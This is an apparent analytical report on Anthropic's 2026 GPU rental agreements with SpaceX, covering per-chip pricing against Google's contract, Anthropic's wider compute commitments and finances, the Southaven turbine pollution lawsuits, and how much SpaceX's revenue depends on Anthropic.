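Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX an average of about $5.27 an hour for each of roughly 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Also in June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU, about $11.46 an hour. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has published how many GPUs the October fee of about $3.1 billion a month covers. That fee would pay for about 370,000 GPUs at Google's price or about 810,000 at Anthropic's June price.

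### Chips, megawatts and monthly fees

The companies and the press measure the rented capacity by the number of chips, by electrical power in megawatts, and by the monthly fee. Converting between these figures requires knowing which chips Anthropic is renting, and the companies have not published a breakdown.

Chip counts combine processors of very different ability. The older Colossus site has H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, does considerably more work. Each GB200 also combines two GPUs with a conventional processor, so "30,000 GB200s" could mean 30,000 or 60,000 GPUs.

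Measuring capacity in megawatts instead of chips partly accounts for the difference between newer and older chips, because newer chips draw more power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 draws up to 1,200. But newer chips also do more computation per watt, so 100 megawatts of Blackwells is worth more to a customer than 100 megawatts of H100s.

The meaning of a power figure also depends on whether it includes cooling and other equipment. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) lists about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" at its two sites and mentions further power for running the buildings. Anthropic's May announcement, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, referred only to "more than 300 megawatts of new capacity".

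Estimates for the 110,000 GPUs in Google's contract show how widely such conversions can differ. Bloomberg suggested "well over 100 megawatts", based on the power needs of the H200, in a report that The Straits Times ran as *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. An investor's newsletter, robonomics, assumed in *SpaceX* that Google was getting Blackwells, and its figures for revenue per gigawatt imply 220 to 250 megawatts.

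The monthly fee is the most precise published figure, but besides GPUs it covers conventional processors, storage and networking, which SpaceX has not priced separately.

### What Anthropic rented at each stage

| Date | Capacity described | GPUs | Power | Full monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | All of Colossus | Over 220,000 | More than 300 megawatts | – |
| 20 May | Colossus and part of Colossus II | – | – | $1.25 billion |
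| June | Colossus and part of Colossus II | About 325,000 | About 590 megawatts (estimate by robonomics) | $1.25 billion |
| October | Nvidia-based capacity, due in full by December | – | – | About $3.1 billion |

Tom Brown wrote in his post on the expansion to Colossus II that Anthropic would add GB200s there throughout June. The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers.

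The older site is better suited to answering users' requests than to training. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and wait for the slowest to finish, so mixing generations wastes the faster ones. Requests are independent of each other, so an operator can send each one to a group of identical chips.

SpaceX seems to have run into this problem. Sources told The Information that the mix of chips had seriously hampered Grok's training at Colossus, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Bloomberg separately reported delays in passing data between Colossus and SpaceX's other data centres, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The chips Anthropic rented may therefore have been worth less to SpaceX than one would expect from their number.

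SpaceX has not published how the chips are split between the two sites. robonomics assumed that Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which left 95,000 newer chips at Colossus II. Anthropic is reportedly giving back roughly 50,000 H200s, which matches the number robonomics assumed, so Anthropic may be returning all the H200s it rents at Colossus.

### The price per GPU

Dividing $1.25 billion by 325,000 GPUs gives about $3,850 per GPU a month, or $5.27 an hour in an average month of 730 hours.

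SpaceX signed its contract with Google on 5 June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, after a ramp-up period at a reduced fee. In return it gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with conventional processors, memory and related components. That works out at about $8,360 per GPU a month, or $11.46 an hour.

The contract also let Google cancel, or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee, if SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline and a one-month grace period, 虎嗅网 reports. Google's fee is therefore tied to the number of chips. Anthropic's $5.27 is an average calculated from two published figures, and its contract may set different prices for different chips.

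| | Chips | Price per GPU a month | Price per GPU an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | H100, H200 and Blackwell | $3,850 | $5.27 |
| Google, from October | Probably Blackwell | $8,360 | $11.46 |
| CoreWeave list price, collected by robonomics | GB200 | $7,670 | $10.50 |
| Spheron list price, collected by robonomics | GB200 | $6,630 | $9.08 |
| SpaceX's offer for returned chips, November | H200 | $3,650 | About $5 |

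CoreWeave rents out data-centre chips, and Spheron is a marketplace for them. Their prices are for on-demand use, which normally costs more than a large multi-year contract, but Google agreed to pay more than either price. Spheron's price is for a GB200 "Superchip", which may mean the whole unit with its two GPUs. If so, the price per GPU is only $4.54.

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. A reader of the robonomics newsletter objected that CoreWeave's revenue was below $10 billion a year per gigawatt, far less than its listed rates would bring in. The reader suggested that CoreWeave had signed most of its contracts earlier, at lower prices. The newsletter estimates that SpaceX charges Anthropic about $25 billion a year per gigawatt and Google $44 billion to $50 billion.

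### Why Google pays more

Most of the difference between Anthropic's price and Google's probably comes from the age of the chips. The newsletter assumes that about 200,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs were H100s or H200s and the other 125,000 were Blackwells. Google's chips probably come from Colossus II, which has only Blackwells, more than 550,000 according to Wccftech.

But the age of the chips is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Anthropic paid Google's price for its 125,000 Blackwells, those chips would cost $1.05 billion a month. That would leave $205 million a month for the 200,000 older chips, or about $1.40 an hour each. In November SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for each H200, even after a discount.

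If all the older chips instead cost $5 an hour, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each Blackwell, half of Google's price. The actual Blackwell price is probably higher, because H100s should be cheaper than H200s and rents may have risen between May and November. Even so, Anthropic probably got a better price than Google for equivalent chips under the June terms.

Anthropic had more bargaining power in May than Google had in June. It rented three times as many GPUs and took over a whole site that SpaceX was struggling to use. By the time Google signed, SpaceX already had a large tenant and less spare capacity. Google also got a delivery deadline, which SpaceX could reasonably charge for. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's agreements contain no such deadline.

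Google needed the chips quickly as well. It described the contract as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. Google also owned about 5 per cent of SpaceX, so it stood to gain if SpaceX's stock market listing the following week succeeded, though there is no evidence that this affected the contract price.

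SpaceX said Anthropic's contract includes "exabyte-scale storage and high-speed networking", which is at least as extensive as the equipment it listed for Google, so the extra equipment in the two contracts does not obviously explain the gap.

SpaceX's other known contract is with Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, which is paying $150 million a month from July for GB300s, a later Blackwell chip, at Colossus II. At Google's price, that would rent about 18,000 GPUs, but the number in the contract is not public, so the price per chip can't be calculated.

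### How many GPUs the October fee covers

Anthropic's October terms include the monthly fee and the delivery date but no chip count, and 钛媒体 described the capacity only as based on Nvidia GPUs. Dividing $3.1 billion by the two June prices gives a range of about 370,000 to 810,000 chips.

The top of that range is unlikely. It exceeds the total number of GPUs SpaceX had at both sites in the early summer, about 770,000, and SpaceX has other tenants and its own models to run. Anthropic was already renting all of the older site, so any chips it added probably came from Colossus II. Those are Blackwells, which cost more than the June average.

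A better estimate starts from the June agreement. If Anthropic still pays $1.25 billion for the original 325,000 GPUs, it is spending another $1.85 billion on new ones. At Google's price, that would rent about 221,000 more, for a total of roughly 550,000. This estimate would be too low if Anthropic got a bulk discount on the new chips, and too high if SpaceX raised the price of the old ones.

Anthropic may have agreed to rent some of the added capacity in the summer. In August, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company had just contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months from October (Bavto, 2026). This is about $1.1 billion a month, and the six months end in March 2027, as does one of Anthropic's non-cancellable periods. Neither company has confirmed that Anthropic was the customer. If it was, this contract accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase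 in its monthly fee.

The equivalent range in power is even less certain. At the newsletter's figures for revenue per gigawatt, $37.2 billion a year would pay for about 0.75 gigawatts at Google's price or 1.5 gigawatts at Anthropic's.

### What delivery by December depends on

SpaceX told investors in June that the main physical limits on AI's growth were chip manufacturing, data-centre infrastructure and power generation. All three apply to the capacity it has promised Anthropic by December.

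Musk aims to have more than a million GPUs, most of them Blackwells, running at Colossus II by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网. That would be nearly double the number in early summer. SpaceX has to buy the chips from Nvidia, which also supplies its competitors. SpaceX plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, but as of June the partners had not settled on specific projects or a timetable, so those chips will not help it meet the December target.

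The chips also need finished buildings with cooling and networking. SpaceX was still building Colossus II in August, when it reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity for the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX can evidently add capacity fast, since it reported only about 1.0 gigawatt in the prospectus in early June.

Electricity is the most contested of the three. Colossus II's data centres are in Memphis, Tennessee, and just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX powers them with gas turbines in Southaven, many of them running without an air permit. It is building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant there, due for completion in early 2027 according to court documents reported by Our Tupelo. SpaceX will therefore probably still rely on the temporary turbines when the last of Anthropic's capacity is due.

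### The dispute over the Southaven turbines

xAI began running 18 temporary turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The number later reached 69. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, and state officials told xAI in a letter that its turbines qualified.

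The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April. It argues that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption and that xAI has in effect built a power plant without a permit. Earthjustice, one of two environmental law groups representing the NAACP, says the Environmental Protection Agency had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

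The plaintiffs say the turbines endanger people living nearby, in a community that Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) describes as predominantly Black. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The court has not yet tested these figures.

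Residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise. They say the turbines run almost constantly, keep them awake and have lowered the value of their homes. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they said rested on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

In the pollution case, xAI argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that the turbines were "mobile sources" outside the permit rules, and that the law allowing private groups to bring such suits was unconstitutional. It also told a federal appeals court that the US military relied on Grok for targeting.

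The state and federal governments have both sided with xAI. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court that shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy". He said that xAI was investing $20 billion in data centres in the state. Mississippi also argued that the suit threatened its power to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. The US Department of Justice claimed the power to end the case.

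Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim in October but let the department take part in the case, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. On 30 October she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the NAACP had standing, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that private suits of this kind were constitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. But her ruling on mobile sources removes one of xAI's main defences.

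Mississippi's environmental regulator issued a permit for 41 turbines at the permanent plant on 10 March, and the NAACP and two community groups appealed, according to People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026). Under a separate order agreed with the regulator, SpaceX was to start removing the 69 temporary turbines in August 2026 and finish by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*.

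Fines alone are unlikely to interrupt Anthropic's supply. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation. Even if the court applied that amount to each of the 69 turbines, the total would be about $8.6 million a day, while Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX roughly $100 million a day at the full rate.

A court-ordered shutdown would be more serious. In the spring, the NAACP asked the court to stop xAI from running the turbines (Lotshaw, 2026, *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines*). If the court agreed before the permanent plant was ready, SpaceX would have to find other power for Colossus II or switch off some of its chips, possibly including Anthropic's. The risk should fall once the permanent plant is running in 2027, unless the appeal against its permit succeeds.

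## Why Anthropic rents short-term compute

Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX because its long-term contracts don't yet supply enough compute to meet demand for Claude. Short-term compute is capacity that a buyer commits to for months instead of years, usually at a higher price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure.

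Cape Fear Advisors point out that the sum almost equals the $5.03 billion SpaceX took in from "Customer B" in the same quarter. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of this compute. The SpaceX agreements can run into 2029, but the 90-day exit makes them work like short-term ones.

### Anthropic's long-term contracts

Anthropic's contracts with its three main cloud suppliers are much firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the minimums below from the November amendment to Anthropic's S-1 and divided each by the length of its contract to get a yearly average.

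| Supplier | Total | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity not delivered |
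| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37.2 billion at the full rate | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. A supplier's breach releases Anthropic from this commitment only if the supplier fails to fix it, according to Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

The three cloud minimums together average about $34 billion a year, less than SpaceX would receive in a year at the full rate. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimums, but SpaceX has become one of its largest suppliers within months of the first agreement.

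Anthropic has several other kinds of long-term supply. It plans to lease more than $160 billion of TPUs, Google's AI chips, through Broadcom, which helps make them. It also has agreements worth up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips. Parekh takes both figures from the October draft of the S-1.

Anthropic leases chips in partners' data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest, some of which may overlap with the Broadcom leases. Anthropic reserves data-centre space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are "more certain".

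### The usage limits that the May deal raised

According to Morningstar, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 billion by early May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its supply of chips could not grow that fast. Developers ran into usage limits, which Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) called "aggressive rate caps", and Anthropic began to move customers to usage-based pricing.

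On 6 May, Anthropic doubled the five-hour Claude Code allowance for Pro, Max and Team subscriptions and for Enterprise plans that charge per user. It also ended the peak-hour cuts for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the API limits for the Opus models.

These changes took effect the same day, although Anthropic expected the SpaceX capacity to arrive over the following month. Anthropic also credited its other recent compute deals for the higher limits, so SpaceX's chips can't be the only reason for them. Knowing that those chips were coming may have let Anthropic use its existing capacity more freely.

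Chief executive Dario Amodei said on stage that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise the limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, so a company that is short of chips loses less revenue by limiting them than by turning away customers who pay by use.

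### Why a company would pay more for short-term capacity

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If its long-term contracts covered exactly that scenario, demand would exceed them about nine times out of ten.

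Renting short-term compute for capacity that a company may not need can be cheaper than signing a long-term contract, even if each unit costs more. Suppose a unit costs $1.00 on a long-term contract and $1.50 at short notice. A company that signs for one more long-term unit pays $1.00 whether or not it needs the unit, and avoids paying $1.50 only if it does. The long-term contract is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the unit is above two-thirds. The 50 per cent surcharge is only an example, since Anthropic has not published the real one.

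The SpaceX deal makes sense as a stopgap if demand exceeds the supply under Anthropic's long-term contracts, cheaper capacity will arrive later, and Anthropic earns more from the extra chips in the meantime than it pays for them.

### Whether demand exceeds long-term supply

Demand for computing capacity exceeded supply in the first half of the year. According to Parekh, Anthropic wrote in its draft S-1 that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144 per cent between the first and second quarters.

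Growth then slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Parekh adds that some large customers, including Microsoft and Meta, had cut their spending on Claude. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers that had violated its usage policy, and some of those sales may not last.

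A chip shortage could have slowed growth, because Anthropic can't sell answers it lacks the chips to compute. Price cuts and departing customers suggest that competition also played a part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed Anthropic's weak third quarter partly on users' dislike of several Claude models and on an impressive rival from OpenAI. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

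In October, Anthropic agreed to terms that would raise its payments to SpaceX well above their third-quarter level, so it evidently still expected a shortage.

### When the cheaper capacity arrives

Some of the replacement capacity is already arriving. In May, Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026. Its spending commitment to Microsoft began in November, and the capacity from Google and Broadcom will start coming online in 2027.

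Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Anthropic will pay about $45.8 billion on its committed longer-term contracts in the year to September 2027, or an average of $11.5 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $4.9 billion on everything except short-term compute. Its long-term supply should therefore more than double, even if Anthropic pays some of the money before the chips are ready. The increase of $6.6 billion a quarter is less than SpaceX's full quarterly fee of $9.3 billion, but a dollar buys more compute under a long-term contract. If demand stopped growing, the added capacity could replace much of what SpaceX supplies.

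Most of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments is further off and less certain. Lambda has yet to secure the lease on a building, and if it fails to do so, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. The deal with AMD, a chip company, also depends on terms for pricing and financing.

Delays are common across the industry. Parekh counts at least 47 large US data-centre projects in 2026 that developers delayed or withdrew, or that opponents blocked. He also cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that only about 35 per cent of the planned pipeline is credible. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others would arrive later than planned, Sean reports. Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives, but it would still have to find the chips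 elsewhere.

### Whether the extra chips pay for themselves

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or about $1.26 for each extra dollar of spending.

This is weaker than the average for the business. Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, and said the short-term compute had reduced this ratio. Using more expensive chips lowers the average but still adds to profit as long as the extra revenue exceeds all the extra costs.

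The $1.26 figure doesn't show whether the SpaceX chips earned more than they cost. Anthropic also uses compute to train models, which may not bring in revenue until a later quarter. Some of the extra revenue would have come without the extra chips, and Anthropic has costs besides compute. On the other hand, a comparison of two quarters leaves out the years of spending Anthropic could lose if a shortage drove a business customer to a competitor.

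Profit before share-based pay and charitable charges rose slightly between the two quarters, so the third quarter's expansion as a whole seems to have covered its costs by that measure. This is weak evidence about the October terms, under which SpaceX's fee nearly doubles from its third-quarter average.

### What happens if SpaceX leaves first

Cape Fear Advisors objects to calling the deal a bridge mainly because SpaceX can cancel before most of the conditional capacity is due. If SpaceX gave notice early in 2027, Anthropic would lose the chips that spring or early summer.

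Replacing them at that speed would be very difficult, because a quarter's fees at the full rate nearly equal everything Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still be supplying capacity, and more than before, but Anthropic has presumably already planned to use it. Anthropic would have to rent other short-term chips at market prices or bring back tighter usage limits, which would probably affect Pro and Max subscribers first.

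SpaceX would also lose a very large customer by leaving, so it would need a good reason to do so. Still, Anthropic gave up a secure supply in exchange for the freedom to leave. A contract that bound SpaceX until the end of 2027 but let Anthropic leave earlier would have been a better stopgap, though SpaceX would no doubt have charged more for it.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute plans range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion. They come from different versions of the S-1 and include different things. The last column compares the $120.5 billion maximum for the SpaceX agreements with each total, whether or not the total includes it.

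| Total | Source | What it counts | Does it include SpaceX? | SpaceX's ceiling as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Purchases of cloud capacity | Yes, at the ceiling | 25% |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity | Unclear | 21% to 22% |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, 21 October | About $450 billion of cloud deals, over $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Probably | 16% |
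| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | The $475 billion plus chip leases | Yes, at the ceiling | 16% |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | Compute commitments, as a round figure | Unclear | 15% |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, 3 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September | At least in part | 13% |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, 14 November | Purchase commitments and leases in the 10 November amendment | At least in part | 13% |

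Kahn's total includes "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. "At least" is wrong because the sum includes SpaceX's $120.5 billion, which is a maximum. The other $269.4 billion was Anthropic's firm minimum to the three cloud companies in the October filing. That minimum has since risen to $276.2 billion.

Forlini's $417 billion is harder to interpret because Forlini dates the deals to 31 December 2025. Anthropic signed its first agreement with SpaceX after that date, and signed its current Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. Either the $417 billion leaves out three of Anthropic's biggest suppliers or the date refers to something else in the filing.

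The two $750 billion totals also come from different calculations. Parekh includes up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic had not yet signed, while Kahn describes a total of commitments. The suppliers Parekh names account for $338 billion of the $450 billion in cloud deals. The remaining $112 billion could cover the SpaceX agreements at the September draft's ceiling of $84.5 billion, but it is slightly less than $120.5 billion.

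The November totals, which come from Anthropic, are the most complete. Rijo reports that "substantially all" of the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure. That total should include at least the months of the SpaceX agreements that Anthropic cannot cancel, but it is unclear how much of the rest of those agreements Anthropic counted.

This total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of this is presumably for the TPU capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves the TPU purchase out of its table of commitments because the cost depends on price and on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Adding the estimated payments would bring the total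 above $1 trillion.

SpaceX accounts for 13 per cent of Anthropic's commitments but a larger share of what Anthropic owes in the next year, because the other commitments stretch as far as 2045. Anthropic reported that $70.7 billion would fall due in the 12 months to September 2027. At the full rate, SpaceX's fees for the last ten of those months come to $31 billion, equal to 44 per cent of that sum.

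### What Anthropic can afford

SpaceX's full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter is about 55 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, using either the $16.8 billion Anthropic first gave investors or the $16.956 billion it later filed.

Short-term compute had already reduced Anthropic's margins. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent, which Anthropic attributed mainly to short-term compute. (Mowshowitz quotes an earlier figure of 11 per cent, which Bloomberg reported before the filing.) If the $5.0 billion of chips cost about 16 per cent more than long-term capacity would have, that extra cost alone would account for the four-point drop.

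Paying the full SpaceX fee of $9.3 billion in the third quarter, instead of Customer B's $5.03 billion, would have raised Anthropic's compute bill to $14.1 billion, or 83 per cent of revenue, and its operating loss to about $4.8 billion. This assumes that Customer B is Anthropic and that the extra chips would bring in no revenue, which is too pessimistic. To bring compute back to its actual third-quarter share of 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need $24.3 billion of revenue a quarter. It could reach that in the first quarter of 2027, the first full quarter at the new rate, by growing about 20 per cent a quarter. It would have to grow faster to cover increases in its other compute bills.

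Cape Fear Advisors calculated Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters after September under two assumptions. If growth continued at the third quarter's pace, revenue would be $193.6 billion, and a year of SpaceX capacity at the full rate would cost 19 per cent of that. If growth slowed as in its weaker case, revenue would be $81.7 billion, and the same capacity would cost 46 per cent.

Anthropic has enough cash to survive a bad year. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. The total is twice what falls due in the following 12 months, and it excludes the roughly $105 billion from its share offering and the stock sale to strategic partners.

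### The optimistic and sceptical readings

Mowshowitz reads these figures optimistically. He points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used little of its investors' money to build the business. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. He dismisses the $80 billion net loss for that period as an accounting effect, because the rising value of Anthropic's shares had increased the value of notes that convert into stock. He thinks Anthropic will need even more compute than it has signed for.

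Past results partly support him. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about two dollars for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025. Zinner notes that this fell to 55 cents a year later because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to. The SpaceX deal could be worth its price if it helps Anthropic keep customers who would otherwise leave.

Kahn is more sceptical, because Anthropic must pay many of its suppliers for years, while most of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, enough to pay SpaceX for three and a half months at the full rate. Two customers supplied about a fifth of first-half revenue, so losing either would be serious.

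Anthropic would also need to be much larger to meet its longer-term commitments. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Suppliers have offered financing, including up to $20 billion from Google, but Google can defer some of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic may need the money most.

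Kahn's concern applies less to the SpaceX deal than to Anthropic's agreements with the big cloud companies. If demand fell in the second half of 2027, Anthropic could give SpaceX notice and would owe it about $9.3 billion more at the full rate. Its minimums with Google and Microsoft would run until 2033, and those with Amazon until 2036. The SpaceX deal is riskier for Anthropic if demand stays high, because SpaceX could insist on a higher price or take back the chips while Anthropic still had customers for them.

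## How far SpaceX depends on Anthropic

In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its revenue from "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If that customer had paid the full monthly rate due from December, its share would have been about 49 per cent. SpaceX could survive losing Anthropic because it has Starlink, its launch business and large cash reserves, but its AI business would probably lose money again.

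Investors use the term "customer concentration" for the share of a company's revenue that comes from one customer. When that share is high, the customer has more power to negotiate prices, and its decision to leave could eliminate much of the seller's revenue. The risk also depends on how long the customer is bound by contract and how easily the seller could replace it. SpaceX and the SEC discussed both points before the company went public.

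### The SEC's question about the contracts

SEC rules don't require a company to publish most contracts it makes in the ordinary course of business. One exception is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent", such as a continuing contract to sell the major part of its products or services. The company must file such a contract publicly as an exhibit, though it may black out some sensitive terms.

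On 29 May SEC staff noted that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement". SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the business did not substantially depend on the agreements. They wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced AI compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also argued that either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement". *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes both the SEC comment and the lawyers' reply.

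SpaceX still had not filed the contracts when its shares began trading eleven days later. The first investors could not read this exchange, because the SEC released the letters only on 13 July, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026). The staff's first letter had contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent offerings. But SpaceX is an unusually complicated company, so the number of comments doesn't show that the staff were especially worried about Anthropic.

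Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX could not treat the contracts as central when selling shares and as ordinary when deciding what to disclose. But "ordinary course" refers to the kind of contract, so even a very large rental can qualify if the company regularly rents out chips. Size matters for the dependence exception, and the deal was already large in June. If a year of Anthropic's fees at the original rate were added to SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the fees would make up about 45 per cent of the total.

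### Customer B's share of revenue

The last column below is a calculation. It replaces Customer B's third-quarter payments with three months at $3.1 billion and leaves everything else unchanged.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Third quarter at the full monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's revenue | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion | $18.8 billion |
| AI segment's revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion | $11.8 billion |
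| Revenue from Customer B | About $1.5 billion | About $5.03 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue | 19.5% | 34.5% | 49% |

Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic based on one unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, Stanciuc reports, but the second-quarter accounts support the identification. The cloud agreements SpaceX signed in that quarter brought in $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and Customer B paid about $1.5 billion. Anthropic was the only large tenant known to have started paying in May. The $1.5 billion also fits Anthropic's reduced fee for May and June, since two months at its original full rate would have cost $2.5 billion.

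Customer B accounted for about half of SpaceX's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and for 70 per cent of the growth in its AI segment, now called Super Intelligence. The segment lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter and made its first profit in the third, when Customer B supplied two-thirds of its revenue. If Customer B had left, the segment would almost certainly have made a loss, because SpaceX would still have had to pay for the chips and buildings.

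The merger with xAI cannot explain the AI segment's growth. *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the segment's revenue a year earlier at $813 million, which already includes xAI and X. Some of the increase came from Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

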